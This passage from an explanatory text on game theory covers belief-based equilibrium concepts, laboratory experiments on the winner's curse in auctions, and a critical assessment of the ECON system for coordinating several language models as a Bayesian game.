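| Level-k and cognitive hierarchy | An assumed level 0 | No |
| Cursed response | Any belief about behavior, treated as unrelated to the state | No |
| Cursed equilibrium | The true frequencies of actions, treated as unrelated to the state | Yes |
| Analogy-based equilibrium | The true average behavior in each class | Yes |
| Berk–Nash equilibrium | The best-fitting of the player's models | Yes |
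| Best response to an assumed finite-level model | The player's own model of each type | No |
| Finite-level equilibrium | The others' actual strategies | Yes |
| Belief projection | The player's own weights | No |

A player can use any rule marked "No" before seeing anyone act, if it knows whatever its belief is about. Rules marked "Yes" describe where players might end up. Players don't have to compute the fixed point if they learn the frequencies or averages from experience, as did the buyer who saw only the companies it bought.

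Learning from experience may take too long, however. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) shows that even an approximate Berk–Nash equilibrium can be hard to find for a single agent with *n* actions and no opponents. The proof turns the search for an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game into this single-agent problem. If the hardest problems in PPAD take exponential time, as many computer scientists suspect, no algorithm can solve the single-agent problem in polynomial time, and no simple learning rule can reach an approximate equilibrium that fast in every case.

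### When local beliefs are enough

A player with a dominant strategy needs no belief about the others. In a second-price auction, for example, bidders who know their own values should bid those values, because their own bid determines whether they win but not what they pay. Level-1, level-2, cursed and equilibrium bidders all bid this way.

These rules no longer agree with equilibrium if the bidders' values depend on each other's information. Suppose each of two bidders sees a signal *x*, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the object is worth the sum of the two signals to both. In equilibrium each bids 2*x*, which is what the object is worth if the rival has the same signal. A fully cursed bidder bids *x* + 1/2, its own signal plus the rival's average signal. So does a level-1 bidder who expects random bids, because random bids carry no information about the rival's signal.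 Both types bid 0.7 instead of 0.4 with a signal of 0.2, and 1.4 instead of 1.8 with a signal of 0.9.

In a first-price auction, a rough belief can be enough, as the earlier example with two bidders showed. The same is true of *n* bidders with independent values spread uniformly from 0 to 1. Suppose a bidder expects its rivals to bid a share *s* of their values. A bid of *b*, up to *s*, wins with probability (*b*/*s*)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected gain is

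(v − b) bⁿ⁻¹ / sⁿ⁻¹.

The share *s* only divides the whole expression by a constant, so it does not affect which bid is best. As long as *s* is at least (*n* − 1)/*n*, the best response is the equilibrium bid of (*n* − 1)*v*/*n*. With five bidders, someone who expects the others to bid their full values and someone who expects them to bid 85 percent of their values will both bid 80 percent of their own. If *s* is lower, a bid of *s* is sure to win, so bidders with high values bid *s*, which is less than their equilibrium bid.

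Designers can also choose rules under which people don't need to think about others' beliefs. Börgers and Li (2019), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, call a mechanism strategically simple if each person can find an optimal strategy from their own preferences, their belief about the others' preferences, and the certainty that the others will not play weakly dominated strategies. The strategy they find must remain optimal whatever else they believe about the others' behavior. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.

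One such mechanism sets a maximum price for a sale. The seller names any price up to the maximum, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer should accept whenever the price is below what the object is worth to them. The seller only has to estimate that worth, not what the buyer believes about the seller. For example, a seller who values the object at 20 and thinks the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 maximizes (*p* − 20)(100 − *p*) and asks for 60, or for the maximum price if it is lower.

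The same idea works for some votes. If one committee member picks two options from a longer list and the others choose between them by majority, the voters can simply vote for the option they prefer, and the first member only needs to know how likely each preference is.

Börgers and Li prove that, if the possible preferences and beliefs are varied enough, the only strategically simple ways for two people to trade are those in which one proposes terms and the other accepts or refuses. This excludes the double auction, in which buyer and seller name prices at the same time and trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The seller wants to ask for slightly less than the buyer offers, and the buyer wants to offer slightly more than the seller asks. Each therefore has to guess what the other expects, so their beliefs about each other's values are not enough to choose a price.

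## How people and language models play games with private information

In nearly all the rules just described, players best respond to some belief, however crude. If real people do this, their mistakes must come from wrong beliefs about others, and correcting those beliefs should correct their actions. But people could also hold a correct belief and fail to find the best action, and it is rarely possible to tell from their actions alone which mistake they made.

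First-price auctions with private values illustrate the difficulty. Bidders in laboratories tend to bid more than the equilibrium for people who care only about their average profit. With two bidders and values spread uniformly from 0 to 1, that equilibrium bid is half the bidder's value *v*. Someone who bids two thirds of it might have one of several reasons:

- They may expect high bids from their rival. If they think a bid of *b* wins with a probability proportional to *b*², they maximize (*v* − *b*)*b*², which gives *b* = 2*v*/3.
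- They may have correct beliefs but dislike risk. If they value a profit at its square root and the chance of winning is proportional to *b*, they maximize *b*√(*v* − *b*), which also gives 2*v*/3.
- They may have some idea of how their rival bids but misjudge how much a higher bid improves their chance of winning.

*Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?* (Ivanov, Levin and Niederle, 2010) mentions an experiment by Pevnitskaya in which wrong beliefs, dislike of risk and misjudged probabilities all seemed to affect people's choices. In another experiment, by Dorsey and Razzolini, people with high values bid considerably more in an auction than in an equivalent choice between lotteries. Most of this difference disappeared when the experimenters showed them their probability of winning.

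An experimenter can separate the two failures by removing the other player, revealing the other player's strategy, simplifying the reasoning, or asking people what they believe.

### Buying a company without a seller

In the company-purchase problem, the buyer should offer nothing, but a fully cursed buyer offers 37.5. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) tested whether people still offer too much when there is no seller to have beliefs about.

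Participants saw 100 cards on a screen, with values from 0 to 99. They turned the cards face down, named a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least the card's value, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. Otherwise they paid and received nothing. The cards took the place of the seller, and everyone knew how they worked.

People still bid too much. Average bids ranged from 29 to 39, depending on the instructions and the order of the tasks, and only 8 to 40 percent of bids were zero. Some participants might have avoided zero because it was dull, so Charness and Levin also ran a version with every value raised by 20. The best bid was then 40, which earned a profit on average. Between 83 and 88 percent of bids were above 40, and the average bids were 63 and 68, compared with the 62.5 that a fully cursed buyer would have bid.

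These averages seem to support cursedness, even though the original theory concerns beliefs about other people. Eyster and Rabin had suggested a looser reading, in which people do not look for the link between an acceptance and the object's value. Crawford and Iriberri similarly replied that something like level-k might describe tasks that are mentally difficult in the same way but involve no other player.

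A simpler version of the task makes these replies less convincing. Half the cards were worth 0 and half were worth 99. A fully cursed buyer thinks every purchase is worth 1.5 × 49.5 = 74.25 on average. Any bid below 99 succeeds half the time, so the best of these bids is 0. A bid of 99 always succeeds but loses 24.75 on average, even by the cursed buyer's estimate. The cursed buyer should therefore bid 0, which is also the correct answer. A level-1 buyer should bid 0 too, if level 0 is a computer that accepts every bid with the same probability.

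Only 30 to 59 percent of bids were 0, depending on the instructions and order. Most of the rest were 99 or 100. People saw that raising a bid from 0 to, say, 60 could not win any extra card of value, but many did not see that 99 was a bad gamble. In most conditions, they lost more money on average than in the version with 100 values.

Charness and Levin checked whether people simply liked the gamble by presenting the possible results as lotteries to 86 other participants. A bid of 99, for example, became an equal chance of gaining 49.5 or losing 99. Sixty-nine participants chose the lottery matching the lowest sensible bid. They chose only once, whereas the bidders had 30 rounds and could have tried something different out of boredom. But boredom is a weaker explanation when the two values are 20 and 119, because a bid of 20 then earns a profit of 10 half the time. Still, only 49 to 58 percent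 of bids were 20.

Charness and Levin conclude that people have trouble working out what they could infer from a future event. Their subjects knew the probabilities, and they made better choices when someone else had done that reasoning for them.

Participants improved little with practice. They tended to raise their bids after failing to buy a card and lower them after buying one, even at a profit. In the version with values from 20 to 119, for example, they lowered their bids after 43 percent of profitable purchases and raised them after only 16 percent. Over 30 rounds, the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out.

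Longer experience can help more. Charness and Levin cite a study by Kagel and Levin in which very experienced bidders avoided the winner's curse. They also cite one by Harrison and List in which experienced traders mostly avoided it in their usual role but often suffered from it in an unfamiliar one. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that firms bidding for American oil leases made profits on average, but that most could have earned more by lowering all their bids by a constant factor. For many firms the difference came to hundreds of millions of dollars.

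### Bidding against one's own past strategy

Ivanov and colleagues noted that the card experiment did not compare the same task with and without a human opponent, and that people might reason differently about a deck of cards than about another person. They therefore studied an auction in which people first played against each other and then against a strategy they already knew.

Two bidders for an object each receive a signal, a whole number from 0 to 10. The object is worth the higher signal to both bidders, so if the signals are 4 and 7, it is worth 7. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid.

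Two steps of reasoning show that players should bid their own signals:

1. A bid below one's signal is never better than a bid equal to it. A player's bid does not affect the price they pay, so a low bid can only lose an object that would have been worth at least its price.
2. Suppose, then, that nobody bids below their signal. If a player with a signal of 4 bids 6 instead of 4, this changes the result only when the rival bids between 4 and 6. The rival's bid is at least both signals, so the player pays at least what the object is worth.

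Bidding one's signal is the only symmetric Bayesian Nash equilibrium. A fully cursed bidder, or a level-1 bidder who expects random bids, instead bids the average value of the object given their own signal *x*, which is

(x² + x + 110)/22.

With a signal of 4, this is 5.91.

In the first part of the experiment, each participant bid once for each signal. In the second part, they bid for each signal again, against a computer that copied their bids from the first part. They received no feedback at any point. A participant who had bid above their signal every time in the first part could do no better in the second than to bid their signal, and did not need to guess what anyone else was thinking.

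One group also saw a list of their own earlier bids. Another group could not bid below their signals, so no one in that group could justify a high bid by expecting others to bid low. The table counts people as overbidders if they bid above their signal, but no higher than 10, in at least six of the 11 auctions.

| | Participants | Overbidders in part one | Also overbidders in part two | Best responses among the latter's bids in part two |
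|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard version** | 62 | 25 | 14 | 23% |
| **Saw own earlier bids** | 46 | 18 | 10 | 15% |
| **Could not bid below signal** | 26 | 19 | 14 | 19% |

In the standard version, people who overbid in both parts gave up an average of 5.62 units of expected profit, about $2.80, and their median bids did not fall. Prohibiting low bids did not reduce the average overbid either. Ivanov and colleagues concluded that the results cast serious doubt on explanations based on beliefs.

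They allowed for three alternative explanations. People might follow a fixed rule, such as bidding the average value given their signal, that only looks like a best response to a belief. They might overlook the link between bids and signals equally in every version, even when the bids are their own. Or cursedness might be a failure to update one's estimate of the object's value, as in the card experiment. The cursed formula still describes the bids under all three, but the first and third no longer explain those bids by a wrong belief about the opponent.

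*A comment on "Can relaxation of beliefs rationalize the winner's curse?"* (Costa-Gomes and Shimoji, 2015) argues that the conclusion rests on misused theoretical arguments and that belief-based models are compatible with some of the observations.

### Small mistakes and flat payoffs

Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, repeated the experiment with 46 students at the California Institute of Technology. The students overbid less than those in the original, but they again changed their bids little when they faced their own past strategy. Median bids were around 3 to 5 for signals below 5, and slightly above the signal for higher signals.

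Camerer and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how little a player can lose by overbidding. If the rival bids their signal, a player who wins pays that signal, which is never more than the object is worth. Every bid at or above the player's own signal is then equally good, even a bid of a million dollars. A participant who bid close to their signals in part one could therefore bid much higher in part two without losing anything.

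They model players who are more likely to choose better actions but do not always choose the best one. A player with signal *s* chooses bid *b* with probability

Pr(b | s) = exp(λU(b | s)) / Σ exp(λU(a | s)),

where U(b | s) is the expected payoff from *b* and the sum covers every possible bid *a*. If λ is 0, the player bids at random, and as λ rises the player comes closer to best responding. In a quantal response equilibrium, all players choose in this way and have correct beliefs about how often others make each bid.

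Fitting a single λ to everyone in part one gave 3.59. At that value, a player with only two possible bids would choose the better one about 97 percent of the time if it were worth 1 unit more, but only 59 percent of the time if it were worth 0.1 more. People who avoid large mistakes can therefore still make small ones often.

Camerer and colleagues used the estimates from part one to forecast part two. They correctly predicted little change, but their forecasts were somewhat too high for large signals. The model fitted much better when λ could vary from person to person. Adding cursed beliefs improved the fit further, but by much less, and the estimated cursedness was only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version with level-k beliefs fitted slightly better still.

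This weakens the original argument against beliefs, which relied on exact best responses, but it does not restore the claim that people best respond. The persistent overbidders in the earlier experiment gave up substantial profits, and the model can account for them only if they respond weakly to payoffs.

### Simplifying the inference

Koch and Penczynski (2015), in *The Winner's Curse*, measured both difficulties in one experiment with two versions of a first-price auction. In the ordinary version, one bidder's signal is 3 above the object's value and the other's is 3 below it, but neither bidder knows whether theirs is the high or the low one. Each can bid up to 8 above or below their signal.

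In equilibrium, both bidders bid 8 below their signals. The bidder with the higher signal wins an object worth 3 less than that signal and gains 5. Each bidder is equally likely to have the higher signal, so each has an expected gain of 2.5. A bidder who bid 2 below instead could win every time, but would gain only 2 on average. If both bid their signals, the winner would lose 3, because the higher signal is 3 more than the object is worth.

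The rules of the second version state this consequence directly. Both players know the object's two possible values, which are 6 apart. Bids can range from 5 below the lower value to 5 above the higher one. If the bids differ by less than 6, each player has an even chance of winning, and the object has the lower value. A player who bids at least 6 more than the other always wins, and the object is then equally likely to have either value. The best bids, measured from the midpoint of the two values, are the same as before, but players don't have to work out what winning implies about the object's value.

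Participants played against each other and then against a computer. The computer always bid its signal in the ordinary version and the midpoint in the second version. The best response to it was to bid 5.99 below the signal or midpoint. The table shows the results for the 50 people who began with the ordinary version and the 46 who began with the second.

| | Average bid, relative to signal or midpoint | Average payoff | Winners who lost money |
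|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary auction, human opponent** | −1.80 | −0.56 | 61% |
| **Ordinary auction, computer** | −3.37 | 0.17 | 45% |
| **Consequence stated, human opponent** | −4.00 | 0.55 | 32% |
| **Consequence stated, computer** | −5.00 | 0.81 | 13% |

Both changes helped, and together they brought play close to the best response. Koch and Penczynski conclude that working out what winning reveals is at least as great an obstacle as forming beliefs. Some of the improvement against the computer might have come from practice. But a separate group that played the ordinary auction against the computer first bid 2.83 below their signals on average, which is still lower than bids against people.

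In the ordinary auction, 27 of the 50 participants gave a best or nearly best response to the computer. But 17 of these 27 had earlier made weakly dominated bids against people, bidding on average less than 3 below their signals. Since they could respond to a simple belief once they had one, Koch and Penczynski suspect that many people never form a definite belief about a human opponent. If so, describing these people as best responding to local beliefs omits the step they find hardest, which is forming a belief.

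The two versions also differ in that both players know the two possible values in the second but not in the first. Koch and Penczynski think this matters little, since a similar gap appeared when people played against the computer, whose behavior did not depend on beliefs.

People can also respond differently to two auctions that are strategically the same. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compares an auction in which bidders are unsure of an object's value with one in which they are unsure of a probability. In the first, participants tended to bid more than the average value given their signal. In the second, they tended to bid less than the equilibrium amount, which is below that average. No fixed degree of cursedness could produce both results, because it would predict the same bids in both auctions.

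### Comparing stated beliefs with choices

Another way to separate beliefs from responses is to ask players what they expect. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker did this in 2008 for games with known payoffs, and found that people's actions were systematically inconsistent with the beliefs they stated. Ivanov and colleagues point out two possible explanations. People may fail to best respond to their beliefs, or they may form one belief when choosing an action and another when answering the question.

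Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, repeatedly asked players for their beliefs and actions in a set of similar games, without giving feedback. These games also had known payoffs, so any difficulty came from predicting the other player's action, not from inferring their type. In the main games, player 1 chose up or down and player 2 chose left or right, with these payoffs (player 1's first):

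| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | X, 0 | 0, 20 |
| **Down** | 0, 20 | 20, 0 |

Friedman and Ward varied X. In equilibrium, player 1 chooses up half the time whatever the value of X, because this keeps player 2 indifferent. Player 2 chooses left with probability 20/(X + 20), which falls as X rises.

People made different errors in the two roles. As player 2, they expected player 1 to choose up overwhelmingly when X was large, but player 1 chose it fairly close to half the time. As player 1, they had only slightly biased beliefs, but for some ranges of belief they chose the worse action more than half the time.

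Suppose X is 80 and player 1 thinks there is a 30 percent chance of left. Up pays 24 on average and down pays 14, but up pays nothing 70 percent of the time. People chose the wrong action in cases like this. To explain why, Friedman and Ward suppose that each extra point matters less to people than the one before. If player 1 values a payoff at its square root, for example, up is worth 0.3 × √80 = 2.7 and down is worth 0.7 × √20 = 3.1, so down is the better choice. Whether an action counts as a best response therefore depends partly on how the experimenter assumes players value points.

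People chose an action more often when their stated beliefs made it more valuable. To compare errors in beliefs with errors in responding to them, Friedman and Ward calculated how people would have played if they had always best responded to their stated beliefs, and how they would have played if their beliefs had been correct but their responses still noisy. The first calculation came closer to the actual choices of player 2, and the second to those of player 1, but neither was accurate on its own. Which error mattered more therefore depended on the role a person was randomly assigned.

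### Language models trained to coordinate

Language models can also fail to best respond to the beliefs they state, which was the starting point for Kang's simulations. In *From Debate to Equilibrium*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead use a system called ECON to train several models' beliefs and choices together, and describe the result as a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

ECON answers questions such as mathematics problems. One language model, the coordinator, reads the question and writes a short strategy for answering it. Three others, called execution models, then write their own answers without seeing each other's. The coordinator combines their answers into a final one.

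An execution model receives the question, the coordinator's instructions and the combined answer. Its type is the history of what it has observed and done. A small "belief network" turns this history into a list of numbers and uses them to choose the model's temperature (how random its choice of words is) and its penalty for repetition. These two settings are the player's action in the game. The language model itself does not change during training.

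The training works as follows:

1. Each belief network estimates the future reward from the settings it chooses.
2. A shared encoder reads the belief states of all the models and produces a summary of the whole group.
3. A central mixing network combines this summary with every model's settings and reward estimate to estimate the reward for the group.
4. The program compares the estimates with the actual rewards and adjusts the networks to reduce the errors.

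A model gets a higher reward if its answer resembles the coordinator's final answer, scores well on the task and contributes to the group's solution. The belief networks learn to predict these rewards, and the lists of numbers they produce need not be probabilities of what another model will do. Researchers therefore cannot simply compare a model's belief with its choice, as Friedman and Ward did with people.

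Xie and colleagues report that ECON outperforms existing methods that use several language models by an average of 11.2 percent across six benchmarks. In their detailed results for five of these, ECON's advantage is 11.2 percent over Tree of Thoughts, which explores alternative reasoning steps, and 6.4 percent over rStar, which they class as a multi-model method. On the sixth, a trip-planning benchmark, ECON met all the requirements in 9.3 percent of test cases, compared with 3.7 percent when models debated for three rounds. The experiments used models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 Turbo, which are now several generations old.

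Better answers do not show that the models are in equilibrium. ECON stops training when the final answer and the training error have stabilized and the average reward is high enough. None of these conditions rules out that one model could raise its reward by changing its own settings. A direct test would hold all the other models fixed, try many combinations of that model's two settings, and check whether its reward rose.

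Xie and colleagues also report that performance improved by 14 percent on average after the system reached equilibrium, but this comparison shows only that the trained system gives better answers. They attribute the weaker results of mixed groups of models to the difficulty of reaching equilibrium. But in one comparison, the mixed group replaced two of three large Llama models with smaller models, which could by itself explain the lower scores. Among small models, the mixed group did worse on one mathematics benchmark but better on another, scoring 74.2 percent compared with 67.7 percent.

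The theoretical results do not establish that training finds an equilibrium either. One theorem shows only that an equilibrium exists if the rewards meet certain conditions. Another result bounds the total loss relative to equilibrium play over *T* steps by a multiple of √*T*, but it assumes that the errors in the reward estimates and in the models' choices both shrink in proportion to 1/√*t* as the step number *t* grows. The sum of those errors grows in proportion to √*T*, so the bound depends on training having already worked well at each step.

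After training, each execution model can choose its settings from its own history, without seeing the other models' answers. Letting the models see each other's answers improved performance by only 1.1 percent and used 42.4 percent more text. But the models had already received much shared information. On three mathematics benchmarks, removing the shared encoder lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 8.8 percentage points. On one of them, removing the coordinator's strategy lowered accuracy from 81.5 to 71.4 percent.

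ECON therefore relies for much of its coordination on a central program that has access to every model's belief state and reward during training. Competing firms could train their agents this way only if they gave that information to a common trainer, and each model would still need the coordinator's instructions when it acted.
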